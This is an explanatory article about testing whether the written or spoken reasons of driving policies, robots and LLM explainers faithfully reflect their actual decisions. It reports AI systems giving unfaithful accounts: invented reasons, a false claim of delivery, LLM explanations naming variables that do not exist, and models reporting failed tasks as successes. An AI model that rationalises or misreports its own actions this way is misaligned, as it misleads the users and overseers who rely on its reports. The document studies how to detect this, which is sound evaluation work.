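The score is the product of five checks, so one failed check makes it 0. If failures were independent, a policy that passed each check 95 per cent of the time would get a perfect score on about 77 per cent of its traces. Four of the checks compare neighbours in the chain. The fifth compares the justification directly with the path, so it can catch a mismatch that the other four miss. Suppose the justification calls for slowing to a crawl at a speed bump, the label is "speed adaptation", and the car slows from 50 to 45 kilometres an hour.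 The path then fits the label but not the justification.

### What a perfect score proves

Proposition 1 in the paper by Foutter and colleagues connects the two kinds of faithfulness. If a policy is mechanistically faithful and the checks never make a mistake, every trace it produces scores 1. A mechanistically faithful policy generates each step from the one before, so neighbouring steps agree in meaning. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can influence the path only through the label between them, so the relevant content of the path must trace back through the label to the justification. All five factors in the score are therefore 1.

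The paper only sketches the proof, which assumes that each link preserves the meaning of the words. Consider a car that always turns right when its label is "turn left" and left when its label is "turn right". Overwriting the label always changes the path, so the path depends entirely on the text, but every turn fails the check between label and path. The equation for mechanistic faithfulness doesn't exclude this car by itself. Foutter and colleagues' example, in which "turn right" produces a right turn, suggests that they mean to exclude it. The proposition is sound if the links are also required to preserve meaning.

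If a trace fails a check, and the check is right, the policy does not meet the definition. In practice the checks can be wrong (in the paper, a trained model called Pinocchio estimates them), and a trace can also fail because the label is too coarse to carry the detail of the justification.

Foutter and colleagues point out that the converse of the proposition is false, because a policy can pass every check and still compute its action without using the text. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot has a network that takes in a camera image of a corridor and then splits into two branches. One branch writes either "The corridor is blocked, so I will stop" or "The corridor is clear, so I will go on." The other sets the motors to stop or go, with no input from the text branch.

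An engineer tests the robot on 1,000 images, 400 of blocked corridors and 600 of clear ones. Both branches recognise obstacles reliably, so text and action agree in all 1,000 cases. The engineer then replaces each sentence with its opposite. The robot still stops in the 400 blocked corridors and drives on in the 600 clear ones. For comparison, she builds another robot whose motor branch receives only the sentence.

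| Test on 1,000 images | Separate branches | Motors driven by the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text and action agree | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Action changes when she adds or removes the obstacle in the image | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Action changes when she overwrites the sentence | 0 | 1,000 |

For the top row, testing more images would not show which robot uses its sentence, because in both robots the image determines both the text and the action. No disagreement in 1,000 cases already puts the true rate of disagreement on such images below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Another 9,000 images would only lower that limit. Changing the obstacle doesn't distinguish the robots either, because it changes the input to both branches at once.

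The difference matters when the robot encounters something unusual. At a glass door, the text branch might write "blocked" because it detects the handle, while the motor branch detects no obstacle and drives on. An operator who had seen the report match the action 1,000 times would expect the robot to stop. Foutter and colleagues similarly hypothesise that faithful reasoning matters most in rare situations, for which the policy has little training data.

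Real policies can fall anywhere between the two robots, with the action following the new text in, say, 300 cases of 1,000. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a connection between trace and decision is more plausible when targeted changes to the trace reliably affect the decision, which is weaker than proof. A missing effect doesn't prove that the policy ignores its text either. If the new text is "The corridor is clear" but the image shows a blocked corridor, a policy that normally uses its text might discount the sentence because of the contradiction. A tester learns more from replacement text that the image doesn't contradict, such as a plan to pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right.

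### Where the written reasons come from

A policy often learns to imitate reasoning traces that another model wrote after the event. Foutter and colleagues trained their policy on recordings of real drives, with reasoning added by Google's Gemini. For each moment, Gemini received a camera image with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn on it, a plot of the same path from above, and a chart of the car's speed. It then wrote two or three sentences explaining the manoeuvre as a sensible response to the scene. Its instructions forbade it to mention the path, the plot or the chart.

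The ban is presumably there because the policy has no access to its own future path on the road, so it would learn nothing useful from justifications that cite it. But Gemini started with the driver's action and produced a reason to fit it, and the driver's own reason is not in the data. If a driver slowed down to look for a house number while a pedestrian stood at the kerb, Gemini would probably cite the pedestrian. From many such examples, a policy can learn which reasons sound right for which manoeuvres. The replies used to train Hi Robot to speak have the same weakness, because a model invented them to fit recorded movements.

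The origin of the training data doesn't settle whether the trained policy is faithful. When the policy drives, it writes the justification before the path, so the path may come to depend on the justification. A policy that brakes because its trace contains "pedestrian at the kerb" reports its own decision faithfully, even if it learned the phrase from a wrong guess about someone else's decision. The training data is a reason for suspicion, but a tester still has to overwrite the justification and check whether the path changes.

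### Which end to change

In a text-first agent, the tester should change the words and check whether the action changes. This test would reveal nothing about a decide-first agent, because its words come too late to affect the choice. For that agent, the tester should change the decision and check whether the words change.

Which links a test covers also depends on where in the decide-first chain the tester makes the change. If the tester edits the message from "red cup out of reach" to "red cup dirty" and the sentence changes to match, the language component is wording the message accurately, but the test doesn't show that the original message matched the decision. To test that, the tester has to change something the decision component uses.

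The most informative test changes the reason for a choice but not the choice itself. With the red cup at 95 centimetres, the program picks the blue cup at 60 because the red one is beyond the kitchen robot's reach. If the tester moves the red cup to 70, within reach, the program still picks the blue one, but now because it is nearer. A language component that receives only the action has no basis for giving different reasons in the two cases.

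Each of the other faults calls for its own change:

| Possible fault | Change | Faithful result |
|---|---|---|
| The language model adds a reason | Change the favourite colour in the profile, which the program doesn't use | The stated reason stays the same |
| The record is out of date | Move the red cup close while the robot is on its way, so that it switches cups | The report gives the new choice and its reason |
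| Execution departs from the decision | Make the gripper drop the cup | The robot no longer claims a delivery, but gives the same reason for its choice |

Some agents need two kinds of test. In a two-level robot like Hi Robot, the written command comes before the movement, so the tester can rewrite the command and see how the arm responds. The robot's spoken reply to the user never reaches the arm, so rewriting it would not change the movement. To test a reason given in the reply, the tester has to change the upper model's decision, for example by altering the user's request, and check whether the stated reason changes accordingly.

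### The human parallel

People can also explain their actions without access to the causes. The clearest cases come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells a case that Gazzaniga and LeDoux published in 1978. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to the patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right. Asked to point to matching pictures, the patient chose a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left hemisphere had seen the claw and the choice of the shovel but not the snow, and the patient invented a reason for the shovel. The kitchen robot's language component was in the same position when it had information about the blue cup but not the distances.

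Healthy people do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Position also affected choices in a version with 378 people and four different nightgowns. Nobody named position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain such a choice by consulting a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. When the plausible cause is also the real one, the report is correct, but only incidentally. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares such explanations with reasoning traces that justify a language model's answer without showing how it arose.

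In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all of them, but they almost never gave the pairs as the reason for their answers, instead saying things like "I like the Tide box." They had the relevant information but based their explanations on something else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also distinguishes the information available to a reporting system from the process that produces its account. A language component that receives the decision record might still give the usual reason for such a decision instead of the recorded one.

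The parallel has limits, partly because people often report how they decide more accurately than these experiments suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, such as size or plot, and then to say how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

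Morris and colleagues tested whether those people could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. They showed an observer all of a person's choices and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, which suggests they had some direct access to their weights. These were deliberate choices between listed features, so the result doesn't overturn the finding on stockings, but it is evidence against the view that human explanations are nearly always guesswork.

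The split-brain comparison is also less clear-cut than the classic account suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can report the presence and location of objects anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, patients who confabulate (give false explanations after certain brain injuries) believe what they say. A language model can produce a rationalisation without any such belief, because it only has to generate a likely continuation of the text.

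The largest difference for testing is that an engineer can overwrite a robot's trace and run the same moment again, which researchers can't do with a shopper's thought about stockings. The engineer can also adapt the observer method from Morris and colleagues by giving a separate language model only the scene and the action and asking it for the reason. If its guesses match the decision record as often as the robot's own reports do, the reports provide no evidence that the robot's language component uses any other information.

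## Checking the wording against a record of the decision

When a robot decides and records its decision before it speaks, a tester can compare each claim it makes with that record. This is the most direct test for a decide-first agent, and it doesn't require access to the language model's internals.

### Counting claims

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying the blue cup to the table and its decision record holds five facts:

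| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Chosen | blue cup |
| Rejected | red cup |
| Distance to the red cup | 95 cm |
| Deciding rule | discard anything beyond 80 cm |
| Status | under way |

The robot says, "I chose the blue cup over the red one because you like blue, and it's on the table." That sentence makes four claims: the robot chose the blue cup, it rejected the red one, it did so because the woman likes blue, and the blue cup is on the table. The record supports the first two claims. It doesn't support the stated reason, and it contradicts the claim that the cup is on the table.

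Precision is the share of claims that the record supports, here 2/4. Coverage is the share of recorded facts that the sentence conveys, here 2/5, because the sentence leaves out the distance, the rule and the true status. Two other sentences show why a tester needs both figures:

| Sentence | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "I chose the blue cup over the red one because you like blue, and it's on the table." | 2/4 | 2/5 |
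| "I chose the blue cup." | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| A sentence with all five facts that adds "and because you like blue" | 5/6 | 5/5 |

Precision detects additions, such as an invented reason or a premature claim of delivery, but a robot can score perfectly by saying almost nothing. Coverage detects omissions, but it stays at 5/5 when the robot adds a rationalisation to a complete account.

Neither figure depends on what the listener asked. If the question is "why not the red one?", the reply "The red one was 95 centimetres away, and I discard anything beyond 80" answers it fully with a coverage of only 2/5. "I chose the blue cup over the red one, and I'm on my way" has a higher coverage, 3/5, but gives no reason. For a why-question, the tester should therefore measure coverage only over the facts relevant to the reason, here the distance and the rule.

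### Matching fields and parsing the sentence back

The simplest way to automate the count is to search the sentence for words that express each stored value. For the deciding rule, a short script might accept "out of reach", "too far" or "beyond 80 centimetres". The script's author has to anticipate every phrasing, and a word search can miss how the words relate to each other. "I chose the red cup over the blue one" names both cups, so a script that only looks for those names would pass it even if the agent had chosen the blue cup.

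Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, compared such scripts with expert judgements of restaurant descriptions. One carefully tuned script correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 99.5 per cent of the time when a text generator had written it, but only 88.5 per cent of the time when a person had. People vary their wording more, so they more often use a phrase that the script's author didn't foresee.

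A parser handles who did what to what better. It turns the robot's sentence back into a meaning frame, which the tester compares slot by slot with the frame the robot started from. The language-understanding software that McShane and Leon use can do the parsing. From "Tom secured a painting to the wall", it recovers a fastening event with the same kinds of agent, object and destination as the original frame. It can't recover the date or the time, 09:02, because the sentence has only a past tense. A comparison would have to count this as lost detail, not an error.

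McShane and Leon did not test this comparison as a check on faithfulness. It could miss errors because their generator and parser share one dictionary. If the entry for "moor" lacked its restriction to vessels, the generator could write "Tom moored a painting to the wall" and the parser would turn this back into the correct frame, so the comparison would not reveal the error. A parser built separately, with its own dictionary, would be less likely to have the same gap.

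### Checking entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Neural networks can learn to judge this from labelled pairs of sentences, and they give a probability that the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner proposed using such a network to compare generated text with its source data. Their method first puts each stored fact into a plain sentence with a template, then runs the network in both directions:

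1. To find omissions, it checks whether the generated text entails each fact in turn.
2. To find additions, it joins all the facts together and checks whether they entail the generated text.

A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes. In one example, the data contain two facts about a restaurant called Blue Spice, that it is a pub and that it is by the river. The generated sentence describes Blue Spice as a place in the riverside area where readers can bring their kids. The network gives a probability of 0.97 that this sentence entails the location but only 0.04 that it entails the pub, so the method reports an omission. The probability that the two facts entail the sentence is only 0.11, because neither fact mentions children, so the method also reports an addition.

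Without further training of the network, the method agreed with a hand-written script on 93.3 per cent of restaurant descriptions. On a second set of texts about more varied subjects, it agreed with human ratings a little over three quarters of the time. Dušek and Kasner then checked 100 disagreements from each set and judged that their method had been right in 45 and 42 of them, respectively. The method's true accuracy was therefore probably higher than these figures, and the script's labels and the human ratings were less accurate than they seemed.

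The checker agreed with expert labels on 97.8 per cent of generated sentences but only 70 per cent of human-written ones. Today's language models phrase things much more freely than the generators of 2020, so the higher figure may not apply to a modern robot's speech. Newer networks may also be more accurate checkers, but a tester would have to confirm that on sentences from the robot in question.

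For the kitchen robot, the additions check would fail the whole sentence without showing whether one claim or two lacked support. To get a figure like 2/4, the tester must first split the sentence into claims, which can also introduce errors. Reasons are especially hard to check. "The red one was out of reach" follows from the record only if the network compares 95 with 80 and applies the rule. A network that only matches related words might reject this true reason, or accept "because you like blue" if the woman's profile were among the facts.

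Dušek and Kasner designed their two-way check for generators that must put every input fact into words. If a robot deliberately selects a few facts for its answer, they suggest either checking only for additions or comparing the text with the selected facts, which are the robot's content specification. The tester would then have to compare the specification with the decision record separately to see whether it left out anything important.

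### Altering the record

A language model can write a correct sentence without using the record. If the cup was at the back of a shelf, "The red one was out of reach" is a natural guess, and a model might produce it even with the reason field empty. The tester can check whether the model used the record by changing one field, generating the sentence again and comparing the two versions.

The new value should be one the model is unlikely to guess. Suppose a simplified record has one reason field, and the tester changes it from "red cup out of reach" to "red cup reserved for a guest". The stated reason should change, and the rest of the sentence should keep its meaning. Changing the status from "under way" to "completed" should change "I'm bringing" to "I've brought" and leave the reason unchanged.

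A language model may word the same record differently each time, so comparing one sentence from before the change with one from after isn't enough. Suppose the tester generates 50 sentences from each version of the record. Of those from the original, 48 give reach as the reason, and 30 of those from the altered version still do. The model didn't use the field in at least those 30 cases, so some of the 48 correct answers were probably guesses too.

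This is the only one of the four tests that shows whether the words depend on the record. Like the edited message described earlier, it can't show whether the record was right.

### JANUS and its evidence rule

JANUS, the dietary assistant, has separate modules for inner and outer speech. Inner speech is text the system uses to control itself, which the user needn't see. When someone makes a request, other modules identify the topic and turn the request into a task with labelled fields. The Inner Speech module then checks whether the required fields are present and chooses to proceed, ask for clarification, switch topic or reject the request. After that, the Outer Speech module words the reply.

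If a user asks how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu, the task needs only the name of a dish, so Inner Speech decides to proceed and consult the database. Another module writes the query, the database returns the value, and Outer Speech puts it into a sentence. If the user asks JANUS to create a dietary profile but gives no daily calorie target, Inner Speech has Outer Speech ask for one, because the designers don't allow a default value.

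When JANUS proceeds with an answer, Outer Speech is subject to the evidence rule described earlier, which requires support from memory or query results for every claim that isn't a safe default. In terms of the cup example, the rule governs precision, not coverage. It also works better for facts about food and users than for JANUS's own decisions, because the evidence bundle doesn't include the choice Inner Speech made. Outer Speech receives that choice as a separate input. If a user asked, "Why did you want my calorie target?", the true answer would be in Inner Speech's output.

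Belcamino and colleagues tested each module separately, using Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and comparing the output with reference answers that they had prepared:

| Module's job | Test items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among 11 topics, or none | 66 | 98.5% correct |
| Identify the task and fill in its fields | 51 | 100% of tasks correct; field score (F1) 1.00 |
| Decide whether JANUS has enough information to proceed (Inner Speech) | 40 | 100% correct |
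| Write database queries | 30 | 100% ran; 96.7% overlap with the reference results |
| Word the reply (Outer Speech) | 31 | average similarity of 0.87 to the reference replies |

The field score combines precision (P) and coverage (C) into one number, F1 = 2PC/(P + C). The robot's sentence about the cups would score 0.44. Belcamino and colleagues count correct fields in much the same way, but they do so for what JANUS extracts from the user's request, not for its reply.

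The tests therefore measure agreement with reference answers, which is reasonable for a topic choice or a database query but doesn't show whether a reply is faithful. The similarity score for Outer Speech compares the meaning of the words in two texts, and a reply with the wrong number of grams could differ from its reference by a single digit. Belcamino and colleagues also write that this kind of similarity doesn't measure faithfulness.

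They came closer by having participants rate 30 replies from Outer Speech from 1 to 5. Six people rated each reply, with the request, the query and the query results in front of them. The average was 4.44 for contextual relevance, a criterion that included whether the reply brought in unsupported content. This is decent evidence that most replies kept to what the database had returned. The average can't be converted into an error rate, though, because a rater might give a 4 for a small invention or for an irrelevant remark.

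Seven language models rated the same replies and gave them 4.87 on average. The models' rankings on this criterion correlated only weakly (0.27) with those of the human raters across all the texts in the study, which also included the output of Inner Speech and the topic module. An engineer who wants to use a language model to check claims against a record should therefore test it against human judgements first.

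Testing the evidence rule directly would take little extra work, because each of the 31 Outer Speech items already contains the request, the query and its results. Someone could split every reply into claims and count the supported ones, or change the carbohydrate figure in the results and see whether the reply changes with it.

The separate tests also miss errors that pass from one module to the next. If the query module retrieves the wrong dish, Outer Speech can have perfect precision and still report the wrong figure. The samples are small too, so a module that makes no mistakes on 40 items could still have a true error rate of up to about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

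### Robots that explain from their logs

Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, studied wording using logs from a real robot arm. In 18 runs, the arm and a person together inspected trays of 12 solid-state drive cases. For each run, software computed the total time, the number of inspections and a "cost", meaning how often the robot was unsure and left a case to the person. The software then produced a stilted but accurate text comparing each pair of runs, 153 texts in total, and a language model rewrote them in simpler words.

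The rewriting cut the most detailed texts from an average of 1,789 words to 132. To check whether the meaning had survived, the researchers counted the words that each text shared with its rewritten version. The similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the level of detail. They conclude that the rewriting preserved the meaning, but counting shared words can't establish that, because "The first plan is cheaper than the second plan" and "The second plan is cheaper than the first plan" contain the same words and would score 1.

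One of the paper's examples shows what counting claims would add. The original text has twelve facts about two runs: four comparisons, six measured values, and the labels "typical" for one run and "atypical" for the other. The language model's first version conveys all twelve. When the user asks for a shorter version, the model drops the word "atypical". Precision is then 11/11, because the model invented nothing, and coverage is 11/12, because it left out one fact. Counting the same way over all 153 pairs would give an error rate, which a single example can't.

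These texts compare finished runs but don't explain the robot's choices. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a way to explain choices made with a behaviour tree, a common way to program robots in which the software repeatedly works through a branching set of conditions and actions. The explainer stores snapshots of the tree and the robot's surroundings, and builds a model of which variables affect which steps. To answer "why A and not B?", it changes variables in the model and keeps the changes that would have led to B.

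In the main case, a simulated robot running a memory exercise stops early instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. The explainer might give the user's frustration level of 0.8 as the reason, and add that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This is more informative than the log entry alone because it includes the threshold at which the decision would have changed.

Love and colleagues tested the explainer by changing one variable at the start, such as the user's attention, and running the tree again. If the robot behaved differently, they asked the explainer about the first difference and checked whether its reasons included the changed variable. In 1,800 trials on randomly generated trees, the change affected behaviour 687 times, and the explainer's reasons included the changed variable every time. In the memory exercise, they did so in all 196 cases where behaviour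 changed.

They then gave two language models the same information, including the tree, a description of how it works and the stored snapshots. Some prompts requested a single reason and others requested several:

| Model | Reasons requested | Named the changed variable | Explanations with a variable that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | one | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| Phi-4 | several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
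| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) | one | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the non-existent variables had names close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the system. So access to a full record did not stop the models from inventing reasons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The explainer gave about ten reasons per answer on average, and as many as 37, so it had more chances to include the right one. A model that gave one valid reason could fail because the researchers had changed something else. When they accepted any valid reason, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59 per cent of the time with a single reason, and Phi-4 only 4 per cent. Both models are also small by current standards, and a newer one would probably do better.

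The explainer's perfect score also calls for some caution. The explainer searches a model built from the same tree that makes the decisions, so a correct program ought to find the cause. It outputs variables and values rather than sentences, so a language component would still have to word them.

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) tested explanations in an earlier system, *REFLECT*, by whether they helped a robot succeed at its task. The system summarised what the robot had seen, heard and done, and a language model used the summary to explain why the task failed. A planner then used the explanation to correct the failure, and this worked often enough for the researchers to call the explanations informative. However, a robot can recover even when the explanation is partly wrong. If a cup slipped because it was wet and the model attributes the slip to a weak grip, gripping harder may still work.

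### Event recorders

Accident investigators need records for the same reason testers do, and some roboticists want robots to carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield and Jirotka proposed such a recorder, an "ethical black box", in 2017. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would also store the internal states of the component that applies the robot's ethical rules, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. What to record, how often and for how long were still open questions.

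*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for what a robot records. Each entry can hold sensor readings, the motor positions the software requested and those the motors reached, the user's text commands, the robot's text replies, and a code for its decision with the reason. Such an entry would put the decision next to the report, as a claim count requires. But the reply and decision fields are optional, so a manufacturer could omit them and still meet the standard. IEEE 7001, a published standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, also covers the needs of accident investigators.

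Storage is limited, and new entries overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists capacities of 17 to 25 hours for a typical flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for one in a car. An agent's recorder with a similar capacity would be useful straight after an accident, but it would no longer hold Monday's decision if a user asked about it on Friday.

The draft also makes the recorder passive, so it receives data from the robot but sends nothing back that could affect the robot's behaviour. Its authors would like robots to use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they concede that a control system that reads its own recorder would break this principle. A separate explainer could avoid the problem if it read the recorder and sent nothing to the controller.

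In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried out the procedure with volunteers. Some staged an accident involving a wearable robot, and others investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and considering their accounts alongside the logged data. If the robot could talk, investigators could treat its explanation as one more account to compare with the log.

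### When the record is incomplete or wrong

All these comparisons assume the record is a good account of the decision. In the earlier case with a green cup, distance ruled out the red cup and a colour rule decided between blue and green. If the program stored only the distance rule, "I chose blue because the red one was out of reach" would fully match the record even though it omits why the robot passed over the green cup. Love and colleagues describe the same problem in their explainer. If its model lacks a link between two variables, some reasons never appear in the explanations.

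A record can also be false. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes trials in which language models planned and carried out robot tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed. Every other model sometimes mistook failure for success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in every trial. If a robot records such a failure as a success, "I've put the cup on the table" will match the record even though the cup is on the floor.

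The reason field in the draft standard for black boxes has a similar weakness. It is free text, so a designer could have a language model fill it in after the decision. The record would then contain a rationalisation, and a spoken sentence that matched it would be no more faithful to the decision than the rationalisation was.

If a robot decides by explicit rules, an engineer can test the record by replaying it. She works out which cup the stored distances and rule select, then compares the result with the recorded choice. If they agree in 460 fetches out of 500, something missing or wrong in the record affected the other 40. Agreement in all 500 would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a hidden rule may happen to give the same answers. She can look for such a rule by changing things that the record leaves out, such as the favourite colour, and seeing whether the choice changes.

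A learned policy usually has no stored rule to replay, so the tester can check claims about what the robot chose, what its sensors measured and whether it finished, but not claims about why it made that choice. A fitted decision tree, described earlier, can substitute for the rule by giving the language model a decision path to put into words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations based on such paths contained far fewer hallucinations than those without them. Giving the model the situations the agent had been in, without the path, sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because the model was more cautious when it had no information.

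A low hallucination rate is limited evidence that an explanation is faithful to the agent's decision. The rate had no significant correlation with how well the language model could predict the agent's next action. An explanation that matches the path is faithful to the tree but not necessarily to the agent, because the tree may use distance where the agent used colour.

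## Checking explanations against a computed reference

When a robot's learned policy records no reasons to compare with an explanation, a tester can sometimes compute a reference instead. If the robot's surroundings are simple enough to describe exactly, software can calculate how good each move is. To learn about the policy itself, the tester can fit a simpler model that imitates it and take the reasons from that model.

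### The value of a move

Suppose a delivery robot is on a wet floor of four tiles, two by two, surrounded by walls. The robot starts on the top-left tile, the charger is at the top right, and a stairwell is at the bottom left. On each move, the robot goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. The run ends when the robot reaches the charger or the stairwell.

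This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the tiles), the actions available in each (up, down, left and right), and the probability that an action takes the robot from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Labels mark the goal and any unsafe states.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that analyses every state of such a process and computes exact probabilities. For each state *s*, it can give *V*(*s*), the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal from there under any policy. For each action *a*, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability if the robot takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards. On the robot's tile, the values are:

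| Move | Possible results | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Up | stays 90%, charger 10% | 1.0 |
| Right | charger 80%, stays 10%, stairwell 10% | 0.9 |
| Left | stays 90%, stairwell 10% | 0.9 |
| Down | stairwell 80%, stays 10%, charger 10% | 0.2 |

Pushing up into the wall is the best move because it never risks the stairwell. The robot mostly stays put, but one push in ten slides it onto the charger, so it gets there eventually. For "right", *Q* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The middle term covers the case where the robot slides into the upper wall, stays on its tile and can switch to "up". The calculation ignores time, and pushing up takes ten moves on average, so a robot with a low battery might do better to go right.

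### From prompt to verdict

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses such values to test language models that explain policies. For the delivery robot, one such test would start with a prompt that describes the floor, the charger, the stairwell and the robot's position, lists the four moves, and requests the best one in a fixed format. Suppose the model replies "right". A parser extracts the word, and a program compares it with the set of best moves, here only "up", and records a failure. Nobody has to judge how convincing the answer is, which matters because "right, since the charger is there" would convince most people.

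Other queries cover the probability of success from a state, the worst action, a ranking of all the actions, and which of two states is safer or more promising. In a ranking, "right" and "left" tie at 0.9, so the program accepts them in either order. Some queries concern dead ends, from which the goal can't be reached, and bottlenecks, which every successful run must pass through.

Many states make poor test questions because almost any answer is right or the correct one is obvious. Gross and Spieker therefore give each candidate a difficulty score and keep the 20 hardest for each type of query. For questions about the best action, the score is 1 minus the share of available actions that are best. The delivery robot's tile scores 0.75 because only one move in four is best. For questions comparing two states, the score is 1 minus the difference between their values, so a pair with success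 probabilities of 0.62 and 0.60 scores 0.98. For questions about which of two states is a bottleneck, they pair the real bottleneck with a busy state that the agent could avoid.

This selection had a modest effect. The selected states produced lower scores than randomly chosen ones in 75 of 220 comparisons, higher scores in 61 and the same score in 84.

### Scores by query and environment

Gross and Spieker tested three open models on seven environments: a slippery grid, two classic puzzles (ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and measuring water with jugs), a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and control of the water level behind a dam. Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, scored 85 per cent on average, and Gemma 4 31B scored 70 per cent. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 43 per cent, below the 51 per cent for random answers, though on randomly chosen states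 it roughly matched them.

Averaging the published scores over the environments gives these results for six of the queries:

| Query | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 81% | 74% | 68% | 54% |
| Best action | 79% | 76% | 51% | 33% |
| Worst action | 88% | 69% | 38% | 37% |
| Ranking of all actions | 95% | 78% | 46% | 64% |
| Is there a dead end in this group? | 76% | 66% | 50% | 46% |
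| Is this state a bottleneck? (two environments) | 100% | 89% | 22% | 54% |

Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 50 per cent on dead ends in every environment. A model that always gave the same answer would get this score, because half of the groups contained a dead end. When all results were pooled, including those for random states, scores were lowest on dead ends (59 per cent) and worst actions (60 per cent).

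The table leaves out the queries about which of two states is safer or more promising. In four environments, every score on these queries was exactly 0 or 100 per cent, even for random answers, which suggests that each score came from very few test cases.

Qwen3.5's scores of 99 and 98 per cent on the two puzzles also raise its average. Both puzzles are famous, so the model may have recalled solutions from its training data. It averaged 79 per cent over the other five environments, with a low of 59 per cent in job scheduling.

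### What a correct answer leaves open

These queries all concern the environment and the best possible behaviour in it, not why a particular policy acted as it did. Suppose two delivery robots both push up against the wall, one because its network learned to avoid the stairwell and the other because a fault makes it push up wherever it is. The model checker computes the same values for both. A language model that knows these values might say that both robots are avoiding the stairwell, which would be a rationalisation in the faulty robot's case.

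Gross and Spieker present passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation. They argue that explanations are built from claims about the environment, such as that a move is unsafe, so a model that gets these claims wrong can't explain any policy faithfully. This holds for explanations that appeal to the consequences of a move. But a model could faithfully report that the faulty robot "pushes up everywhere" without knowing any of the probabilities.

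A model checker can also evaluate a fixed policy. For example, if the delivery robot always goes right, it reaches the charger with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Gross and Spieker mention this option, but their published tests use optimal behaviour. Evaluating a fixed policy would check claims about where its choices lead, but still not claims about why it makes them.

They suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same models in settings too complex for a model checker. A low score is a good reason for caution, since a model that misjudges a small grid will probably misjudge a kitchen, but a high score is less reassuring because rewording the description of an environment can change the results.

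### Fitting a tree to the policy

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* takes its reference from the policy's behaviour by fitting a decision tree that imitates the policy, a process called distillation. An algorithm first fits the tree to a set of the policy's choices. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to situations the policy might never have reached, adds the policy's choices for those situations, and fits the tree again. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it does require running the policy on new situations.

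To explain a move, the software follows the tree's yes-or-no questions from the top to the chosen action. A template turns the answers into text, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". A language model receives this decision path, the action, a description of the environment and three example explanations written by a person.

The main test used a simulated search-and-rescue task in 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Agents follow one of three strategies. "Search" agents explore every room first, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore both. The researchers wrote these strategies as explicit rules, so they knew which one each agent was following and could check explanations against it. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a test based on optimal moves. But a decision tree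 can probably imitate explicit rules more easily than it can imitate a neural network, so the results may be better than they would be for a learned policy.

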